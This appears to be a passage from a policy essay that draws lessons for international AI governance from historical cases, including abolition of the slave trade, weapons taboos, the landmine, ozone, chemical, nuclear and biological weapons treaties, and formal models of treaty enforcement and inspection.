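Politicians accepted abolition because the abolitionists could help or hurt them politically. In 1791–92 abolitionists sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, far more than the number of voters in the previous election. The conservatives who dominated Parliament feared wider voting rights much more than the end of the slave trade. By conceding abolition, they could seem responsive to the public without giving up power at home. After the Reform Act of 1832, neither main party could safely offend Dissenters, who made up about 21 per cent of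 the electorate. The gap between the two parties was never more than 16 per cent of the vote in the elections from 1835 to 1857.

Kaufmann and Pape call this arrangement a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, two groups support each other's favourite measures. The abolitionists in Parliament, known as the Saints, would not compromise on slavery and agreed on little else, so they had no votes to trade. Politicians accepted the whole cost of abolition in return for the respectability or electoral support it brought.

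Gwee and Tan put more weight on belief. They studied the parliamentary votes on whether to end the patrols and found that support for the patrols depended mainly on ideology. Their result is compatible with the political explanation, because the convictions of some voters and members of Parliament can give others a selfish reason to agree. Moral conviction can therefore change what a state does even when many of its leaders do not share it, provided that the believers are well organised and the main parties need their support.

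The abolitionists did not always win. In 1841 they brought down a Whig government that wanted to lower the duties on foreign sugar, but in 1846 Parliament equalised the duties on foreign and colonial sugar. Cheap sugar was popular, and this was the only time the public mobilised against the abolitionists. British demand then helped to raise production of slave-grown sugar in Brazil and Cuba, and by the late 1840s slave exports from West Africa were close to their historical peak. Parliament still kept the patrols, rejecting a motion to withdraw them in 1850.

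Britain was also unusually safe from attack. Its navy had defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar in 1805, and a rival that took over its slave trade might become richer but was unlikely to conquer it. Governments that give up a weapon often take a greater risk.

### Why armies stopped using poison gas

Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) asks why people came to regard gas as uniquely disgraceful when armies went on using explosives and flamethrowers. A taboo in this sense is a rule so strong that most people will not even consider breaking it. Price thinks neither the cruelty of gas nor its limited usefulness can explain the taboo. People have denounced many new weapons, including the submarine, as cruel and then grown used to them.

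The difference with gas, on his account, was partly an accident of history. The Hague Conference of 1899 had banned shells whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before anyone had a useful weapon of that kind. Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in April 1915, and both sides then used gas on a large scale. Because of the earlier ban, critics could call this a breach of an existing rule and not just another ugly invention. After the war, to win tariffs and funding, the American chemical industry and the army's gas service exaggerated how powerful gas was, which frightened the public so much that it strengthened the case for a ban. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war, and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which the chemical industry supported, also banned possession.

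In the Second World War the main powers held large stocks of gas but did not use them against one another in battle. The obvious alternative to a moral explanation is fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the Geneva Protocol only on condition that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it. Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36 and Japan used it in China, with little retaliation to fear in either case. Iraq did the same to Kurdish civilians in 1988.

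Churchill's conduct in July 1944 suggests that both explanations are partly right. He asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany and told them it was absurd to bring morality into the matter. They advised against using gas, mainly because Germany could retaliate and gas would not win the war. Churchill was unconvinced but gave up, grumbling that he could not take on the parsons and the warriors at the same time. Military advice stopped the plan, but he evidently expected moral opposition too.

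Price also argues that the taboo had influenced the military advice. Officers expected never to use gas first, so they neglected to train and equip their armies for it, and this made gas an awkward weapon when war came. This is plausible, but it makes the two theories hard to separate, because an unprepared army could be evidence for either. The clearest sign of a moral change is that governments accused of using gas now usually deny it, which shows that even an offender expects to lose something by admitting the truth.

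### Is there a taboo on nuclear weapons?

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because armies value them far more than gas. No state has used one in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation could explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them against each other. In a 1999 article and in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald examined wars in which the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation, including Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. She argues that American leaders came to see nuclear weapons as morally and politically unusable, and that this belief helps explain why they accepted stalemate in Korea and defeat in Vietnam without using them.

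Her evidence from the Korean War is useful because it concerns leaders who disliked the taboo. At a meeting in March 1953, President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons. They saw the taboo as an obstacle created by public and allied opinion. As with the abolitionists, the moral conviction mattered even though it was held largely by people other than the leaders.

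In most of these wars, there were also military reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In Korea, using them risked a wider war with the Soviet Union, and American commanders wanted to keep their limited stock of bombs for Europe. In 1967, a group of physicists advising the Pentagon on Vietnam concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage against scattered guerrillas. Colin Powell, the top American military officer in the Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that it would have taken many small nuclear weapons to seriously damage a single Iraqi armoured division in the desert. Lamberth and Scharre, who generally treat reciprocity as the main reason for restraint, still call the nuclear taboo a rare case in which norms have played a part, especially against states that could not retaliate, though they add that the taboo may be weakening.

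In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino tested whether ordinary Americans shared the taboo. In 2015 they gave a representative sample a story about a war that Iran had started. According to Preble's *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* (2017), the war in the story had already killed more than 10,000 American service members. The president could order an invasion, which would probably kill another 20,000 American troops, or bomb an Iranian city. Different groups read different versions of the air strike, so the researchers could separate dislike of nuclear weapons from dislike of killing civilians.

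According to Sagan and Valentino's summary in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, 56 per cent of respondents preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to the invasion, and 67 per cent preferred a conventional strike that would kill the same number. The 11-point difference suggests some special dislike of nuclear weapons, but not enough to turn a majority against them. In a third version, where the nuclear strike would kill 2 million civilians, most respondents no longer preferred it to the invasion, but Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60 per cent would still approve of it.

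The researchers also offered some respondents a way to end the war without either attack. Iran's supreme leader would lose political power but remain a spiritual leader, with immunity from prosecution for war crimes. Only 41.1 per cent accepted the deal, and 40.3 per cent still chose the nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 people. Since the deal would have saved the American soldiers too, those who chose the strike cannot have been thinking only about American lives. Preble suspects a wish for revenge, and some of the respondents' written comments support him.

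The survey is limited because respondents risked nothing and, in its scenario, Iran had attacked first. Preble warns that Americans might be less willing to support a nuclear strike if the United States had started the war. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery ran a modified version of the experiment and argued that most Americans believe it is wrong to attack civilians, and that support for a strike falls when the survey prompts them to think about law and ethics. Sagan and Valentino maintain that Americans' commitment to sparing civilians is shallow.

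The survey does not refute Tannenwald's theory, which mainly concerns officials, who know more about the consequences and would have to give the order. But the results make it risky to rely on voters to stop a president. At least 59 per cent of respondents would have supported a decision to strike, even if they preferred something else.

### The landmine treaty and the states that left it

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, and it can lie in the ground for decades after a war. Six private organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They and the International Committee of the Red Cross publicised the injuries of farmers and children, which turned a technical question for soldiers into a humanitarian one. They also challenged the military case for mines. In a 1996 study that serving and retired officers endorsed, the Red Cross argued that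 anti-personnel mines had rarely made much difference to the outcome of a war.

Formal negotiations in Geneva worked by consensus, so any major power could block a ban on anti-personnel mines. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed these talks by inviting willing governments to return to Ottawa a year later and sign a complete ban. The United States joined the final negotiations but asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The other states refused, and President Clinton did not sign the treaty. It was signed by 122 states in December 1997 and entered into force in March 1999. The treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of the mines and allows no reservations.

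More than 160 states eventually joined the mine ban treaty, and together they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan all stayed out. Those five held most of the world's remaining stocks, so the treaty did poorly at bringing in the states with the most to lose. It still had some influence on outsiders. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992 and did not lay them in large numbers for decades after 1991, though in November 2024 it agreed to supply them to Ukraine.

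The treaty's own members faced a sterner test after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and laid mines across a long front. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They said that the military threat to members of the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their soldiers might need more freedom to defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland, which has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, announced its own plan on 1 April and gave similar reasons. A withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice:

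| State | Joined | Parliament voted to leave | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 2005 | 16 April 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 2003 | 8 May 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 4 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 19 June 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 25 June 2025 (lower house) | 20 February 2026 |

Ukraine, another member, told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty because Russia had never joined and was using mines on a massive scale. Whether Ukraine can legally do this is disputed, because the treaty has no provision for suspension and a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends.

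The humanitarian argument had helped to build majorities for joining in these parliaments when war with Russia seemed unlikely. Once war seemed possible, and voters and generals came to think that mines might help to keep out an invader, the parliaments voted by wide margins to leave. In Finland, 157 members voted to leave and 18 to stay. These countries' governments still promised in 2025 to keep protecting civilians.

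The ban still restrained the five states to some extent. None of them withdrew when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and they waited three years after the 2022 invasion to do so. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to remain and warned against weakening the stigma on mines. Its border with Russia is short and remote, which may have made staying easier, so geography as well as principle could explain why it stayed.

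States have kept the ban on blinding lasers more easily. They adopted it in October 1995, after the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned against a weapon designed to leave soldiers blind for life. No army had yet used such a weapon widely. All five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council are parties to the ban, which is not true of the landmine treaty. The United States cancelled one laser programme at about the time of the agreement, so states gave something up, but not much, since no country's defence plans depended on blinding people. CNAS judges that the ban has worked remarkably well and credits its clarity, but no state has yet had to keep it while believing that blinding lasers could prevent a defeat.

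Moral argument has changed what governments can openly defend, and in Britain it persuaded Parliament to accept heavy economic losses. It has been less reliable where a government believed that restraint might make it lose a war. A government that expects advanced AI to bring only wealth would be roughly in Britain's position in 1807. One that expects a rival's AI to threaten its independence would be closer to Finland's position in 2025, and a moral case for restraint will probably have to come with some assurance about the rival.

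## How have states restrained technologies that were also profitable?

Governments have restrained profitable technologies when the business could survive the restraint. The treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons forbade harmful uses but left large civilian industries in place. To protect the ozone layer, governments banned the ozone-depleting chemicals themselves, and manufacturers earned money by selling replacements. When governments tried to limit fossil fuels, which had no cheap replacement, the United States refused to take part, and China and India accepted no limits. These cases test economic motives more directly than the battleship treaty does, because AI, unlike a battleship, earns money in peacetime.

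### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators and propelled aerosol sprays. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. Ozone blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs from most aerosols. The ban cost little because pump sprays did the same job. European governments mostly refused to follow. Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest CFC producers, influenced the British government.

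DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also fought regulation at first, but in 1986 it supported an international limit. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes much of this change to profit. The loss of the aerosol market had left American factories with too much capacity, and CFC prices had at best kept up with inflation for more than a decade. DuPont's scientists had found possible replacements by the late 1970s, but all of them were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research because customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs.

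DuPont expected replacements for CFCs to sell for five to ten times as much, and few rivals had the skill to make them. It needed governments to create a market for them by restricting CFCs. Refrigerator makers could afford the higher price because the coolant was a small part of a refrigerator's cost.

Science and politics mattered too. British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont's own scientists concluded the next year that growing production would deplete ozone under almost every scenario they tested. The company also thought strict American regulation was inevitable if industry did nothing, and an international limit would at least bind its foreign competitors as well.

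In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve CFC production and consumption by 1998. Scholars disagree about how close the replacements were by then. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, thinks American manufacturers had already begun to switch. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested this by counting how often patents and scientific articles mentioned the 14 most promising replacement molecules. Mentions were few before 1987, with a flat trend. They then rose by about 400 per cent in patents and about 500 per cent in articles, relative to similar industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. A second statistical method gave increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

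Dugoua finds that patents on CFC replacements climbed gradually after the Montreal Protocol. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they would have rushed to patent them as soon as the treaty created a market. Chemists had long known in theory which molecules could replace CFCs, but they still had to learn how toxic the molecules were and how to use them in existing equipment. Governments therefore signed the treaty expecting replacements that were not yet ready. Companies could make the first cuts by recycling CFCs and using them more carefully. As the replacements improved, governments agreed in 1990 and 1992 to end CFC production.

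### The American figures for Montreal and Kyoto

The Reagan administration was divided over Montreal until its Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits to Americans would far exceed the costs. EPA reached the same conclusion. Sunstein compares EPA's estimates with those that the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer made for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, in which rich countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels:

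| Action | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all parties | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | +$3,554 billion |
| Montreal, United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | +$1,352 billion |
| Kyoto, all parties | $12 billion | $325 billion | −$313 billion |
| Kyoto, United States alone | 0 | $325 billion | −$325 billion |

On these figures, neither treaty posed a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. It would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, and joining Kyoto would have left it worse off even with full compliance. The ozone layer's long-term survival still depended on other countries. The EPA projected that 50 per cent of the layer would be gone by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States acted, and 1.2 per cent under the Montreal Protocol.

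The two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable. EPA used 1985 dollars, counted benefits as far ahead as 2165 and put a money value on preventing more than five million American deaths from skin cancer. Most of its total is therefore the value of lives saved rather than income, so the government's motive was self-interested but only partly economic. The Kyoto estimate, in 1990 dollars, depends heavily on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and the cost to the United States could have ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion. But these differences are too small to close the gap between the two treaties' benefits relative to their costs. Montreal's benefits would still have exceeded its cost if EPA had overstated them a hundredfold. Kyoto's benefits would have had to be 27 times larger to cover the main estimate of its cost.

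Kyoto's benefits were small partly because the treaty required only modest cuts and exempted China, India and other developing countries. Nordhaus and Boyer expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Their figures show that Kyoto was a bad bargain for Americans, but they don't show that a stronger climate treaty would be one too.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* criticises Sunstein's method, objecting that national totals are a poor guide to political action because policy does not always follow them. DuPont's influence seems to support that objection. But in both cases the largest companies wanted what the national totals favoured. American industry ended up supporting Montreal and bitterly opposed Kyoto, so these two cases cannot show whether the totals or the companies mattered more.

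In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or exempt developing countries. President Clinton's government signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway but never asked the Senate to approve it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001. Many of the countries that did join had promised little. Russia's target was its 1990 level of emissions, and by 1997 economic collapse had already cut its emissions to 30 per cent below that level.

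### How a treaty can enforce itself

There is no world government to punish a state for leaving a treaty or refusing to sign one. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) therefore asks which agreements states would keep out of self-interest alone. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

Suppose ten countries share a polluted sea. Cleaning up costs a country 5 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, including itself. A country acting alone would pay 5 to gain 2, so it does nothing. If all ten clean up, each gains 20, pays 5 and ends up 15 ahead.

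Now let some of them sign a treaty and do whatever is best for the members as a group:

1. Two members would gain 4 each and pay 5, so they would not bother.
2. Three members would gain 6 each and pay 5, so they would clean up and be 1 ahead.
3. If one of the three left, the other two would stop, and the one that left would lose its gain of 1. So it stays.
4. A fourth country already enjoys a benefit of 6 without paying anything. If it joined, it would gain 8 and pay 5, which leaves 3. So it stays out.

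The treaty stops growing at three members, although all ten countries would be far better off if everyone joined. This is why, in Barrett's models, treaties that must enforce themselves can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

A penalty on outsiders can change the result. If members refuse to trade with outsiders, and this lowers each outsider's payoff by 4, the fourth country gets 2 by staying out and 3 by joining. The same reasoning applies to each remaining country, so all ten join.

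With only two countries, a treaty may not need a penalty. Suppose cleaning up pollution costs a country 5 and benefits both countries by 3 each. A country that acts alone loses 2, so neither would do it, but if both act, each gains 1. If either stops, the other stops too, and both lose that gain. The United States and China could be in this position over AI, as long as each would notice that the other had stopped complying before the other could gain a lasting lead.

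Threatening a penalty works only if a treaty's members would carry it out. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that the Montreal Protocol met this condition and the Kyoto Protocol did not. Montreal's members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. They had their own reason to enforce the ban, since it would stop CFC production from moving to those countries. The threat was enough to bring countries in, so members never had to use the ban.

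Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that exceeded its emissions limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to agree to its limit for that period, so it could demand one generous enough to offset the penalty. It could also withdraw, as Canada announced it would in 2011. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but in 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target.

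The Montreal Protocol also rewarded poorer countries for joining. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90 per cent of its CFCs. The treaty gave developing countries an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 rich countries paid their costs through a fund that had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. This side payment was small compared with the benefits that the EPA expected for the United States alone.

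Barrett doubts that a trade ban would work as well for climate change. Almost everything people buy takes energy to make, so a ban would have to cover most of world trade, and members would hesitate to impose it. He recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries, each with suitable enforcement. AI could pose the same difficulty if most traded goods and services came to depend on it.

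### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans making and keeping chemical weapons, whose use in battle most armies already regarded as taboo. Its negotiators had to distinguish the weapons from the products of an enormous legitimate industry. Manufacturers use thiodiglycol in inks and dyes, but it can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. Phosgene killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

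The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose, because many chemicals have both civilian and military uses. A company may make phosgene for plastics, in quantities that suit that purpose, but nobody may make it for war. Companies must declare production above certain amounts, and international inspectors may visit their plants.

Chemical companies had good reasons to accept a ban on chemical weapons. They earned very little from these weapons, so they would lose few sales. Their reputation was already suffering because Western firms had supplied materials and equipment for Iraq's chemical weapons. In 1989 the public also learned that a West German company had helped Libya build a poison gas factory. Without a treaty, each government might have imposed its own export controls, and companies preferred a single set of rules. At a conference in Canberra in September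 1989, representatives of the world's chemical industry told governments they supported a ban.

Chemical companies' main worry about the Chemical Weapons Convention was that inspectors would learn trade secrets. American and European companies helped design the inspection procedures and opened plants for trial inspections. Under the strictest procedure, one member country can demand an inspection in another at short notice. Plant staff may then cover sensitive equipment and log off computers, provided they show in other ways that the plant isn't making weapons.

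The convention also made it costly to stay out. Members may not sell the most dangerous chemicals to non-members, and from April 2000 they could no longer trade a second group of chemicals, including thiodiglycol, with them. When the US Senate debated the treaty in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that staying out could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, and the estimate came from an interested party, but supporters could use it to present the treaty as good for business. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, five days before it entered into force.

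Governments gave up chemical weapons, which some of them no longer valued much. For that reason, Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, considers chemical and biological weapons an easier case than autonomous ones. Industry tolerated inspection because of the commercial terms, but those terms could hardly have persuaded an army to give up a weapon it thought it needed.

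### Nuclear power in exchange for no bomb

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is a more explicit exchange. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear industry. In return, the treaty recognises their right to nuclear energy and commits other members to help them develop it. The nuclear powers also promise to negotiate disarmament. According to a textbook chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, members may export nuclear material and specialised equipment only where international inspections apply. A country that refused inspection therefore risked losing its supply of fuel and reactors.

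West Germany and Japan were the most important countries to persuade, since both had the industry to build a bomb and hoped to export nuclear technology. Their companies feared that foreign inspectors would steal designs for new reactors and enrichment plants. They also complained that American and British competitors would escape the cost and disruption of inspections, because the treaty did not require the nuclear powers to accept them.

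President Johnson answered the second complaint in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian plants to the same inspections, and Britain made a similar offer. Researchers at Karlsruhe in West Germany addressed the first complaint by proposing that inspectors measure nuclear material at a few strategic points instead of moving freely around a plant. The International Atomic Energy Agency built this idea into its standard inspection agreement. Even so, West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975. Japan waited until 1976, after securing inspection terms as favourable as those of the European Community.

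American military protection probably mattered more to both governments than access to nuclear energy. Because they relied on that protection, they had less need for a bomb and a strong reason not to quarrel with Washington. The commercial terms removed an objection to a treaty they could already accept on security grounds.

The line between civilian and military use is also less clear than it is for chemicals. Enrichment plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, as can reprocessing plants, which recover plutonium from used fuel. In 1974 India, which had not joined the NPT, exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Trager notes that some critics think sharing civilian technology has led states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have developed. If they are right, offering the technology as an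 inducement to forgo weapons partly defeated its purpose.

### Did any treaty stop the profitable part?

None of these treaties made its leading members give up a large and profitable business without a replacement. The chemical and nuclear treaties were hardly aimed at such businesses. The Montreal Protocol did phase out a billion-dollar product, but people could still buy refrigerators, and the companies that had sold the old coolants were best placed to sell the new ones.

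The United States restrained part of its civilian nuclear industry without waiting for a treaty. In 1977 President Carter indefinitely postponed commercial reprocessing because he feared that plutonium would spread. France, Britain and Japan continued reprocessing. The decision cost American utilities little, because they could use fresh uranium instead, which turned out to be cheaper. After President Reagan lifted the restriction in 1981, no American company opened a commercial reprocessing plant.

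The Kyoto Protocol came closest to restraining the main profitable uses of a technology without substitutes. Igor Shishlov and colleagues found in 2016 that every country that took full part had met its target for 2008–12, a better result than Sunstein and Barrett had expected. But nine of those countries did so only by buying credits from abroad, and much of the overall reduction came from the collapse of industry in Eastern Europe. The two largest emitters, China and the United States, had no binding limits.

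Britain's abolition of the slave trade is an exception, but Britain acted alone and largely for moral reasons. Its example does not show that rival states would agree to give up profits together.

This set of cases is biased because it leaves out technologies that governments stopped before anyone could earn money from them. Dozens of countries have banned human reproductive cloning, for example, and no industry had to close. Forgoing future profits may be easier than giving up present ones, since nobody yet has a job or a factory to defend.

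### Could narrower AI be the substitute?

This gives some hope to people who want to ban superintelligence but keep useful AI. A business that wants new medicines or faster translation only needs a system that does those jobs. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists although it cannot plan or act on its own. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, argues that AI tools under human control could provide most of the benefits people want from AGI. The same year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own.

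The history of the Montreal Protocol partly supports this idea. If Dugoua is right, a binding limit can create a market for replacements, so governments need not wait to set one until safer AI systems can do everything that riskier ones do. They could start with a loose limit and tighten it as the safer systems improve. A limit set above the level of systems already on sale would not take any existing product off the market.

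The main objection is that customers may want the qualities that make AI dangerous. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that systems that act on their own will outcompete those that only give advice, because requiring human approval at every step slows the work. General ability is also valuable, because a firm can use one system for many tasks instead of buying one for each. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) goes further and claims that AI has no substitute and that its civilian and military uses cannot be separated. That is too sweeping, since the usefulness of a narrow system varies by task, but he is right that civilian and military uses are harder to separate for AI than they were for chemicals.

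A purpose test like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention would do little to prevent loss of control over AI. Phosgene is safe enough in a well-run plastics factory, so the treaty targets its use as a weapon. An AI system that escapes human control could do great harm even if its developer only wanted to sell accounting software. A treaty against that danger would have to limit what AI systems can do, whatever their purpose, so it would come much closer to restricting the capabilities that make them profitable.

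AI companies' incentives may also be the reverse of DuPont's. DuPont was replacing a low-margin product with a higher-margin one. AI developers that expect their largest profits from their most capable systems would earn less by replacing them with less capable ones, unless the most capable systems proved too unreliable to sell or competition drove their prices down.

A partial substitute could still make an agreement easier. In the earlier example, a state gives up 4 by abandoning a technology that costs 10 and earns 14. If it could switch to a narrower version that costs 8 and earns 11, it would give up only 1, and a much weaker fear of the more capable system would justify the change. But this counts only civilian income. A government may also want the most capable AI for its military advantage, which a better refrigerant could not provide. Even if a narrower system satisfied every paying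 customer, that government might still fear its rival.

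## How much of arms control is explained by military usefulness and verification?

States mostly limit weapons they can do without, when they can check that others comply. These two conditions predict the record of arms control better than either money or morality does alone, but they do not explain how a government comes to think it can do without a weapon. Military usefulness is a security motive, while verification affects whether states that already want a limit can safely agree to one.

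### Value, horribleness and feasibility

In Lamberth and Scharre's framework, governments decide whether they want to limit a weapon by weighing its military value against its horribleness. The limit must also be feasible, which depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can follow it in practice, whether states can verify one another's compliance, and how many states must take part.

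Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control works best on weapons that are not especially valuable. Their main example compares nuclear and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering, yet the nuclear powers keep them while almost every state has renounced chemical weapons, so the suffering a weapon causes doesn't explain whether states give it up.

Some limits failed because they were not feasible, even though states wanted them. Maritime law once required a submarine to surface, give warning and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried to obey this rule in the First World War, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. Outright bans have generally lasted better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Legal form seems to matter little, since states have broken binding treaties and kept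 informal understandings.

The framework is weak because nobody measures military value in advance. A historian who knows that armies gave up a weapon may too readily conclude that it was useless. CNAS rejects the simplest version of the argument, that states only ban useless weapons, but it offers no scale for comparing a weapon's value with its horribleness. A weapon's value also depends on the state's other weapons, as the history of biological weapons shows.

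### Why the United States gave up germs

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons had some technical value. American trials at sea in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread germs over a very large area, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme.

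Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons would help win a war. An infection takes days to disable a soldier, the wind can carry it the wrong way, and the United States could already answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon reportedly told his speechwriter William Safire that he would never use germs and would respond to a germ attack with a nuclear one. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that biological weapons were cheap, so they might one day give small countries the power to kill on a scale then possible only for nuclear powers. By that argument, a country with a large nuclear arsenal benefits if nobody has biological weapons.

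Public feeling also played a part. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas trial, and the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had drawn wide criticism. But most of this anger concerned chemicals, and Nixon kept the American stockpile of lethal chemical weapons, promising only not to use them first. He gave up biological weapons, which had caused less outcry but which his advisers thought were less useful. This suggests that military value mattered more than public horror.

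The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States could accept such weak terms because it had already decided to give up biological weapons regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

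The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that pretended to make civilian medicines. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. A senior scientist who defected in 1989 revealed the scale of the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation.

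Soviet leaders had nuclear weapons too, but they evidently thought biological weapons were worth a great deal of money and risk. The two superpowers judged the same weapon differently, so "low military value" reflects a government's opinion as much as the weapon itself. Restraint usually depends on reciprocity, but Washington did not rebuild its own biological arsenal after accusing Moscow of cheating in the early 1980s, because it saw little need to match a weapon it did not want.

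Members later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, arguing that inspectors would probably miss a country determined to cheat, while exposing drug companies' trade secrets and American defences against biological attack.

### Why inspection can be dangerous

That objection is an example of a general problem. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states arm at all when an agreement could leave them equally safe at lower cost. The usual answer is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find it incomplete, because a state could prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. Their explanation runs as follows:

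1. Two rivals would both gain from a deal in which one or both stop arming.
2. Either might cheat in secret, so the deal needs a good enough chance of catching a cheat.
3. If spies and satellites provide that chance, the rivals can make a deal without inspectors.
4. If they don't, the state that promises restraint has to let its rival look inside.
5. Inspectors also learn other things, such as where its bases are and how weak its defences have become.
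6. If this knowledge would make it profitable for the rival to attack or to arm, the state refuses to be so open, and there is no deal.

A simplified version of their model shows what "good enough" means. Let *p* be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, *d* the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded, *G* the value of the new weapons to the cheat, *k* the cost of trying and *R* the reward for compliance, which the cheat loses once the rival finds out. If the future counts almost as much as the present, a state keeps the deal when

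(*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)) × *R* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Suppose *p* is 0.2, *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 2. Cheating then has an expected gain of 6 and an expected loss of 2 + 8*d*, so the rival must have at least a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. If satellites provide only a 30 per cent chance, the rival will want inspections. Suppose also that any inspection that raised the chance above 70 per cent would reveal so much that attacking became attractive. The two states could then agree on any chance of detection between 50 and 70 per cent. But if inspections became that revealing at 40 per cent, no level of inspection would satisfy both states.

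In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was arming, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Distrust would not prevent a deal, because inspectors would see cheating as soon as it began.

### The evidence from Iraq, the 1930s and the Cold War

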